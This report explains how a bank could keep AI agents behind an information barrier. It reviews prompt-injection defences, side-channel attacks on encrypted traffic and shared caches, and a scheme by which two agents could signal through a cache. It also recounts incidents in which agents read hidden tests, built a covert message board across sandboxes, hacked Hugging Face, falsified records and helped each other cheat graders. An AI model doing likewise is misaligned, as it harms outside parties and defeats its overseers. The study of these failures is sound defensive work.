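Blocking an action can also reveal restricted information. Suppose a program tries a forbidden action only if the first bit of a secret key is 1. Anyone who can see whether the program is blocked learns that bit. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of about one bit per run, because preventing it would make them very hard to use.

According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL is vulnerable because it retries failed programs in a loop that the interpreter doesn't track. An attacker who can exploit the loop learns one bit from each attempt and can base the next attempt on it.

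A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Learning one bit rules out half of them, but the remaining 1.7 × 10³⁸ are still too many to search. If each run leaks one new bit, 2¹²⁸⁻ⁿ values remain after n runs, and an attacker has the whole key after 128. At ten seconds a run, this takes about 21 minutes.

The bank's secrets are much smaller than the key. The target's name is only about nine bits, so learning it takes about nine runs, and learning whether there is a bid takes one. If the bank limits retries to ten, the key is still safe, with 2¹¹⁸ possible values left, but ten runs are enough to reveal the target's name.

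### A guarantee checked by computer

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close these gaps. Every value in it has a label, and so does the agent's conversation with the model. When the model writes code, the code inherits the conversation's label. If a step depends on a secret and would change a conversation labelled public, LLMbda stops the run. The retry loop is inside the tracked program, so an error message from one attempt carries its label into the next.

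Every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, has been proved to satisfy a form of noninterference. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. The proof applies directly to the software that calls the model, which leaves less room for a mistake between the theory and the working system.

The guarantee still allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. Garby and colleagues put a limit on this leak. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that a run fails to finish under two different secrets, and let Δ be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each visible result. Then:

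Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If every run finishes, Δ is zero and the observer learns nothing. If runs fail 10% of the time when there is a bid and never otherwise, Δ is at most 0.05. This bound applies to a single run, so a bank that uses LLMbda should also limit how often anyone can restart an agent on the same secret.

The proof assumes that developers label the data correctly and put a check on every tool that can send something out. If someone mislabels the offer letter, LLMbda will enforce the wrong label.

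Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran 16 tasks three times each, then repeated them with nine different attacks. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so its totals are smaller.

| Agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed (of 48) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
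| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |

Two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user told the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a fake one in the same file. About two-thirds of the attacks had little chance because they needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use. Two of the other 423 succeeded.

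Switching on CaMeL's checks cut the number of tasks it completed by nearly half. The margins of error are wide because there were only 16 different tasks, but Garby and colleagues cite a comparable drop for TypeGuard, a similar system. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks before its developers switched on its policies and 8 afterward.

Even without the checks, only five attacks on CaMeL succeeded, because dividing the work between two models had already stopped nearly all of the hijacking. An information barrier still needs the checks, because the division doesn't stop the deal agent from emailing the trading desk if the banker's own request leads it to do so. Only the checks compare what the agent sends with who may read it.

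Randori avoided most of the loss in completed tasks by endorsing data, which means marking chosen untrusted data as trusted. The planning model decides what to endorse before it sees any real data. Without endorsement, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data can't release a secret, since it changes only the trust part of the label. Randori's good results therefore don't show that secrecy checks have little effect on task completion. An equivalent step for secrets would let the planning model decide what may leave the deal compartment, which would defeat the purpose of the barrier.

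### Who decides on a release

The deal team must sometimes share restricted information with outsiders. The lawyers need the target's name, and the public eventually gets an announcement. Labels alone would block both disclosures, so somebody has to authorise declassifying the information. No proof can establish whether a particular release is wise.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proposes one option, a design called FlowSeal that uses a separate model call. The paper tests FlowSeal against disguised requests. In one attack, an outsider sets up a shared page with a blank section for the agent's notes, and the agent fills it in as part of the joint work. FlowSeal cut the leak rate for this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%.

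In another attack, the outsider gives the agent a list of true and false records and asks it to delete some. Its refusals reveal which records are true. An agent working with live Gmail and Notion accounts leaked 34.7% of the protected items this way under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. Across all the tests, agents using FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

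A leak rate of up to 3.3% is impressive for a personal assistant but probably too high for a takeover, where one leak can do serious harm. The bank could use such a model to reject bad releases and have a person approve the rest. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) ties each approval to the exact content, the recipient and the versions of the source documents. The approval works once, and the sources keep their labels. If the deal agent changes a figure after compliance staff have approved a memo, the memo needs a new approval. An agent also can't remove a label by passing the data to a helper.

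Human approval works only if people read what they approve. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of those requests were probably harmless, which gives users little reason to read each one carefully. Labels can reduce the number of requests by letting safe actions proceed automatically.

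Some systems also allow releases automatically under a rule called robust declassification, which lets an agent send a secret to someone who isn't on the list of readers if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to send it. The reasoning is that nobody has hijacked the agent, so the release must be intentional. This suits a user who wants to share their own files, but not a barrier between two parts of a bank. A deal agent that had read only internal documents could send the target's name to the trading desk, by mistake or on purpose, and the rule would permit it. The bank should turn the rule off, which Kim and colleagues note administrators can do in their system, though this leads to more approval requests.

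A bank may also want rules about what happens after a release, such as a requirement that compliance staff always receive a report. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks one action at a time and has no natural way to state rules about a whole run, such as a rule that something must eventually happen.

### Results saved for later

CaMeL and FIDES were designed for one agent handling one request. If an agent saves information for a later request, the label has to be saved with it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice and the label showing where the number came from is lost, the agent may treat the number as reliable.

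The SPA system stores each result with its label. When a new request arrives, the planning model sees a description of the stored results but not their contents. It writes a complete plan, and the software checks the plan before running any of it. No attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded in a version that spreads tasks over several requests.

Switching on the label checks again caused a large drop in completed tasks, from 53.0% to 29.0% in the original test and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the longer one. Memory was less of a problem. With the checks on, the agent still retrieved an earlier result about 90% of the time when one was available and useful.

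In a bank, a stored description such as "Valuation of the target, final offer" reveals a good deal even if the planner can't open the file. A planner that serves both compartments should see only the descriptions that the current user may read.

### Messages between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that individually secure agents can form an insecure system. They connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, one that reads a database, and one that sends messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

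The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Since CaMeL trusts the user's request, and the orchestrator was now in the user's role, the messaging agent treated the planted instruction as genuine. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

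The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool has returned, and data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks are probably too weak to measure how well the strongest models are protected.

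On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies on who may receive which data. The results show that outsiders couldn't redirect the agents. They don't measure whether a deal agent's confidential information would stay on its side of a barrier, or how much enforcing that would reduce task completion.

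Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through repeated attempts. It still has the leak through skipped steps because it uses CaMeL's interpreter. It also assumes that agents form a tree in which each has one superior. Many real systems have agents that talk as equals or share a memory store, and supporting these systems needs further work.

### Commands whose effects nobody can predict

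Many agents can use a command line, where one short command may open hundreds of files and contact several websites. A check before the command runs can't determine what it will do. Kim and colleagues' system, FlowSh, therefore runs each command in an isolated environment and tracks the files it opens and the sites it contacts. FlowSh then gives the command the labels of all those files and sites.

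FlowSh holds changes to files in a temporary layer and applies them only after a check. It stores labels with the files, so the labels persist when the agent starts a new session. It checks each network request before it goes out, because nobody can take back what a website has received. Even fetching a web page counts as sending data out, since the page's address can contain a secret. Kim and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read web pages still posted on a public wiki and exchanged messages with other agents.

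The researchers tested FlowSh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and a set of 89 programming tasks. The attacks were unusually severe because the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote once it had read a planted instruction. None of 40 attacks succeeded when FlowSh simply blocked forbidden actions. This is more reassuring than a test in which the attacker must first persuade the model, because the protection didn't depend on the model resisting.

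FlowSh completed 58.8% of office tasks without approvals and 88.2% when a simulated person could approve exceptions. The figure was 96.1% for an environment that allowed everything but asked about each action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than that environment per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer per programming task. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the test doesn't show how well real staff would decide.

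The losses were concentrated in tasks that combined confidential and untrusted data. Without approvals, FlowSh completed all 15 runs that used confidential data from trusted sources, but only 6 of the 27 runs that also involved untrusted data. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27. A deal agent that reads the other side's contracts alongside the bank's own valuation routinely combines both kinds of data. To reduce the number of approvals, the bank can have one agent extract the contract terms into a form with fixed fields, as it might already do to limit oversharing. A person can then check the form before the main deal agent uses it.

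## Leaks through timing, message sizes and shared caches

The length of a message, when it is sent and how much computing it takes to produce can each reveal something about the deal agent's work. Labels and checks don't control any of these, because they apply to what the message contains.

Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds only a small constant to a message's length, so an internet provider, or anyone on the same Wi-Fi network, can see the size and timing of every packet that passes between the bank and its model supplier. Another customer of that supplier can't see the bank's packets, but can time its own requests, which may run on the same machines. If the bank runs both of its agents through one model service, the trading agent is in much the same position as that other customer.

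### How a streamed answer reveals its topic

A language model writes one token at a time, and most chat services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. If every token travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token. The sentence "The bid is confidential" would appear as packets of 3, 4, 3 and 13 characters, counting spaces, plus a fixed overhead per packet.

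In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets alone can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. They had a model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic rather than a question they had already seen.

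The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, classifiers that used only packet sizes did about as well as those that used both sizes and timing, while those that used only timing did much worse.

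### One conversation in 10,000

Nearly half the conversations McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering. An internet provider that monitors a popular chatbot would find far fewer, and this changes what a flag means. If a share b of conversations concerns the topic, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose the provider monitors a million conversations, of which 100 (one in 10,000) concern the topic, and its classifier catches 50 of them.

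| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that concern the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.043% (1 in 2,343) | 427 | 10.5% |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 50 | 50% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but at that rate 199 of every 200 flags are wrong.

McDonald and Bar Or made the same projection from their own results. For 17 models, they estimated that a classifier that catches a fifth of the target conversations would have 100% precision. For four of those models, the estimate fell to 10.5% when the classifier had to catch half. One false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions would give that 10.5%, and 2,343 is a fifth of the unrelated questions they collected. The 100% estimates therefore probably mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of about that size.

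A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 800 would still produce no false alarms in such a test about 5% of the time. It would flag 20 of the provider's conversations on the sensitive topic and 1,250 on other topics, a precision of 1.6%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, says that nearly every flagged conversation would be about the sensitive topic, but this claim deserves less weight than the post's warning that the estimates are projections from limited data.

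The risk is much higher for a bank that an observer has singled out. If one in 20 of the deal team's conversations concerns takeover law, and a classifier catches half of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,343, about 98% of the conversations it flags will be about takeover law. The observer still has to choose the topic and train the classifier in advance. Picking out one company among 500 would be harder than recognising takeover law, and McDonald and Bar Or didn't test anything so specific.

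### Reconstructing the conversation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover the question and the answer themselves. Their attack works in four steps:

1. The attacker signs up for the same application as the victim and records thousands of conversations together with their encrypted traffic.
2. The attacker finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's.
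3. A language model uses these as examples and writes a likely answer, choosing only words whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
4. A second model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, keeps the one whose traffic matches best, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% on medical and legal conversations, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. Across their three measures of similarity, the examples found in step 2 already averaged about 69% for the medical conversations and 52% for the legal ones. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how much text the later steps recovered.

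The results for legal answers are better evidence. For DeepSeek's chatbot, character-by-character similarity rose from 42% for the examples to 90% for the reconstruction. For answers sent through GPT-4o's programming interface, which usually puts two tokens in each packet, similarity reached only 49%. The medical questions all followed one form, which helped the attack because the attacker's own examples closely resembled the victim's question from the start. A deal agent that fills in the same memo template every day would give an attacker a similar advantage.

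Speculative decoding also leaks information through timing. A small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. On two servers that used this technique, Zhang and colleagues could identify a conversation's topic, out of ten medical topics, about 77% of the time using only the number of tokens in each burst. For GPT-4o they did little better than guessing. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) cites an earlier finding that when the drafts come from a store of existing documents, the pattern of bursts can reveal what is in the store. A bank that drafts from such a store should therefore give each compartment its own.

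### Recognising what a team of agents is doing

An agent plans, calls tools and goes back to the model many times during a task. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) argues that this makes an agent's traffic easier to recognise than that of an ordinary chatbot conversation.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including research, bargaining and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When it could see only one agent's traffic, it was right 66.5% of the time if the agents talked to each other directly and 78% if a central planner coordinated them.

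These conditions favoured the observer because the researchers recorded the traffic before it reached a real network, every agent used the same small model, and the classifier had seen labelled examples of all ten kinds of task. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it had trained on teams organised differently. Even so, an observer who saw the deal team's agents move from research to contract analysis could reasonably conclude that a bid was getting close.

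### What a shared cache reveals

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Model services cache the results of this work and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, tested a prompt with a 2,119-token opening. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the opening was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. If customers share the cache, a sender who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody else has recently used the same opening.

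Suppose all the bank's agents begin their prompts with a company's name, followed by two thousand tokens of standard instructions. The trading agent can send this opening once for each of the 500 listed companies. Most replies take about 150 milliseconds, but the reply for a company the deal agent is working on takes about 33. If the trading agent already suspects a particular company, it needs only one request. A fast reply doesn't prove there is a bid, since another department may have asked about the same company.

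The order of the prompt strongly affects how easily an attacker can tell a right guess from a wrong one. The service compares prompts from the first token and stops at the first difference, so if the name comes after the instructions, right and wrong guesses both benefit from the cached instructions. Many services match text in blocks of 16 tokens. At the speed Addagada measured, matching one extra block saves about a millisecond, which is hard to detect over a network.

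In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks of this kind. In one, the attacker had to find a hidden token among 467 candidates, and succeeded 92.4% of the time against a model with 14 billion weights but only 6.2% against one with 1.8 billion. The smaller model processes prompts faster, so the cache saves less time and the timing difference is harder to detect. When each customer had a separate cache, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time.

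### Which services separate their caches

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, May 2026) tested whether commercial services keep customers' caches apart, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey sent a long random prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. A faster reply or a reported count of cached tokens would show that the accounts shared a cache. Fahey found no sign of sharing between accounts when using the three services directly.

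Customers shared a cache when the requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes prompts to many model suppliers. OpenRouter uses its own credentials with each supplier, so the supplier treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one customer. When a request followed another customer's matching prompt, Groq always reported cached tokens and Fireworks replied measurably faster. OpenAI reported enough cached tokens to indicate sharing in only 4.8% of cases. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own credentials for each supplier.

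A bank can make OpenRouter's mistake on a smaller scale if its deal agent and trading agent share an account. All three services reused cached work within a single account, so the supplier has no reason to keep the two agents apart. Shared credentials can therefore cause leaks through the cache as well as useless logs, as they did at Virtu. The bank should open a separate account for each compartment and repeat Fahey's test between them, because some suppliers separate caches by organisation and may treat two accounts of one bank as the same customer.

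The bank shouldn't rely on timing alone for this test. In Fahey's same-account test, Groq's replies were slower on average when it used the cache than when it didn't, and only the count of cached tokens showed that the cache was in use.

### Padding and batching

Suppliers can hide token lengths by padding, which means adding a random amount of meaningless text to each packet. Cloudflare introduced a fix for all customers of its Workers AI and AI Gateway services after researchers at Ben-Gurion University used token lengths to read encrypted answers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Other suppliers declined or didn't reply.

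Padding lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. That judgment is reasonable if the observer is looking for one conversation in 10,000, but someone already watching the deal team can tolerate many more false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or also tested two alternatives on OpenAI's version of the same model. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Batching worked much better for most other models, but it makes text appear in jumps. Fake packets typically double or triple the traffic.

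Padding by the model supplier protects only the connection to the supplier. If the bank builds its own chat page on top of a padded service, the bank's server removes the padding and may then stream the answer to the banker's laptop one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of setting up a model service and found full protection in only one, the suppliers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They explain that popular software for building chat pages doesn't support padding, and that adding it to the standard message format can break other programs.

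For traffic between agents, the bank has a simpler option. It can switch streaming off and send each answer whole, which hides the individual tokens. It loses almost nothing by doing so, because streaming exists to save people from waiting for text, and nobody is watching when one agent reads another's output. An observer can still see the length of the answer, the delay before it and the sequence of requests. Pouryousef and colleagues could still identify a team's task 54% to 59% of the time after they removed every measure of size from their data. Sending packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals would hide much more, but it would use a lot of bandwidth and slow the agents down.

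### The cost of separate caches

Separate caches give better protection than methods that only obscure the signal, because they remove it. One method adds a secret value, different for each customer, to the calculation that decides whether two prompts match, so identical prompts from two customers never match. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, already offers this.

Giving each user a separate cache makes the server repeat work. Yan and Zhang simulated 500 users and found that separate caches increased the median wait for the first token by 44% to 46% on their 14-billion-weight model. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, a server with a shared cache could handle about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. A bank would probably lose much less speed and capacity, because it needs only one cache for each compartment and agents on the deal team could still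 share one.

Several designs try to prevent leaks without losing the benefit of a shared cache. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) separates users only where it detects suspicious overlap between their prompts. Addagada proposes sharing the standard instructions and separating everything after them, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit, but hasn't measured it. Yan and Zhang's own system, Mirage, keeps one cache for all users and delays replies once a user starts trying many different continuations of a sensitive prompt. It reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less.

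Mirage does not delay the first guess, which is sensible when the secret is a long passage that takes thousands of guesses to recover. But a trader who has heard a rumour of a bid may need only one guess to confirm it. A barrier around a bid should therefore use fully separate caches, even though they are less efficient.

### Which leaks an agent could use

Packet sizes mainly threaten the client's secret. An outsider can learn about the bid from them, but the trading agent normally can't see the deal agent's packets. The exception is a trading agent with a command line and administrator rights on a server it shares with the deal agent. It could record the deal agent's traffic with tcpdump, a standard tool, as Pouryousef and colleagues did on the machine running their own agents.

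A shared cache is more serious for containment because an agent can test it with ordinary requests that break no rule on reading files. A language model can't time its own replies, so the agent needs another way to measure the result, such as a short script that calls the model service and records the delay or reads the count of cached tokens. The bank can make this harder by keeping the access key in a custodian program and removing the count from replies. It still needs separate caches, since an agent may find another way to call the service.

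Two cooperating agents could also use the cache to send messages, as they could with a shared scratch folder. Suppose they have numbered the 500 companies in binary, which takes nine digits, and agreed on a long passage of text for each digit. The deal agent sends the model only the passages whose digit is one in the target's number. The trading agent then sends all nine passages in separate requests and works out the target's name from which replies come back quickly. A filter would not flag the deal agent's requests, because none of the passages needs to mention the bid.

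Separate caches stop this exchange, but information can still leak through the load on a shared server. For a bid worth billions, the bank should run the two compartments on separate servers, which removes both the shared cache and the shared load.

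## Agents that look for or use information they were denied

Separate caches and servers close two routes between the deal agent and the trading agent, but a bank can't foresee every route. The routes it misses matter more if an agent searches for them. In several studies and incidents in 2026, agents searched for such routes even though no one had hijacked them or told them to cross a boundary. Most were looking for something that would help them finish the task their developers had set.

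### Coding agents that opened the hidden tests

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) set out to measure how teams of coding agents share work. At University College London, they gave small programming tasks to teams of up to 16 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and graded the programs with a hidden set of tests. The tests were hidden only by being stored outside the agents' working folders. Nothing stopped the agents from opening them, and no instruction forbade it.

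Out of 1,902 runs, agents opened the tests in 234, the model solution in 77 and another agent's private instructions in 129. In 16 runs, they read a finished solution from a different run. These counts leave out files the agents opened through the command line, so the true numbers may be higher.

The researchers then moved the real files and left decoys with the same names. They ran 244 more teams. At least one agent opened the decoy tests in 80% of these runs, and at least one opened a decoy of another agent's instructions in 66%.

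The 80% isn't comparable with the 12% of runs in the main study (234 of 1,902). All the later teams had eight agents, and most had members with contradictory versions of one rule, the situation in which agents had looked most often before. A run also counts even if only one of the eight agents looks. If the agents had acted independently, 80% of runs would correspond to about 18% of agents looking.

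Calling this cheating would be too harsh, because programmers routinely read the tests for their code and the agents openly reported what they had found. Those with contradictory rules also had a good reason to look for the correct one. But a barrier also has to stop agents that are curious but mean well. For example, a trading agent might open the deal folder just to settle a disagreement between two public sources about how many shares the target has issued.

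### A message board between isolated agents

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files and networks an agent can reach. Agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to have no contact, but many of them could use the same internal store of software packages. Those agents all logged in with one shared credential, much as Virtu's staff shared logins to its customer database.

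On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. The shared credential already allowed the agents to leave files there, so they didn't have to defeat any security control.

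The store had become a covert channel. Unlike the two agents with the scratch folder, OpenAI's agents hadn't agreed on a code in advance, but their first notes were plain requests that any agent could understand. So even if nobody has arranged a way for a bank's agents to communicate, the bank can't assume that they won't.

By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to step in before the agents did serious damage elsewhere.

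| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The message board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and withdrew the shared credential from new work, but resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
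| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's leaders for incident detection and response didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July, although responders had described it a week earlier. Wells Fargo Advisors had a similar problem when its units held separate pieces of evidence about one broker. OpenAI staff treated the 5 July incident as a software compromise and repaired the software. On 8 July the agents started a new message board in the rebuilt store.

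### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The tests that resumed on 7 July used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting weaknesses in them and using login credentials that other people had accidentally made public.

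They ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They also took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised.

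Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The damage was therefore less than that level of access might have allowed. The failure of confidentiality was still severe, because the agents obtained private material from a company that had no part in the test.

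### Why hundreds of agents joined in

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

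Unlike the agents in the London study, these agents had a relevant rule. Their instructions told them to solve each task through one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. But many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to reach the message board.

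OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents were seeking information that the test was supposed to keep from them.

The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help other agents cheat, and because they generally tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances at a task so that others could learn from the result. So in the two-agent bank, the deal agent might answer a trading agent that asks for help, even though it gains nothing if the trading desk makes money.

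Training had probably strengthened these habits. OpenAI had rewarded its models for collaborating through an approved tool, and some had also learned to collaborate through unapproved channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents that started the July message board had also trained while the earlier board was available. A leak during training can do lasting damage, because closing the channel doesn't remove what the model has learned about using it.

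Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that the model made errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their counts are good estimates, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

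They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. All the examples were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, a bank shouldn't rely on a transcript from inside the sandbox.

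### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do at their most capable, so it ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work and without the detailed instructions and action reviews it uses in its products. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that these protections were missing, and warned in July that such disclosures can also serve as marketing. The independent investigation has since confirmed the main events from the agents' own messages.

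In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents compromised systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI used its normal product instructions and harness. An ordinary office agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. The cybersecurity filters are less reassuring for a bank, because they detect hacking, and a trading agent can open a badly protected deal folder without hacking anything.

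The behaviour began before the hacking tests. On 8 May an agent tried to get around the network limits to complete a spreadsheet, and the agent that left the note on 12 May was trying to find a protein file. Both tasks depended on material the agents couldn't reach. A bank can easily create the same situation by asking its trading agent for a valuation that only the deal team has. The bank should let the agent report that it can't do a task, and shouldn't score that report as a failure.

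Experts disagree about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits because OpenAI clearly never intended the agents to hack another company. A barrier has to stop both an agent that is overeager to finish its task and one with bad aims, so its design doesn't depend on who is right.

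### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the software store from its research environment and shut down the research model. It is limiting outside connections to a short list of approved destinations and running high-risk work inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control. It is also checking the other services agents can reach, so that none becomes a way around the sandbox. The two-agent bank could similarly give each compartment its own package store, templates and shared folders, or make any common ones read-only.

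Other changes address the slow response. OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, where it had used such monitoring less. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building signals, including unauthorised communication between agents, into its rules for escalating an incident.

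The pause rule is probably the most useful of these changes, because it requires the opposite of what staff did on 27 June, when they understood what the agents were doing and let the test continue. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but monitoring designed after an incident tends to be good at detecting that same incident. Monitoring also works best when agents write down their plans, as these agents did.

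### Similar cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Sophos, a security company, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and that the earliest case dated from April.

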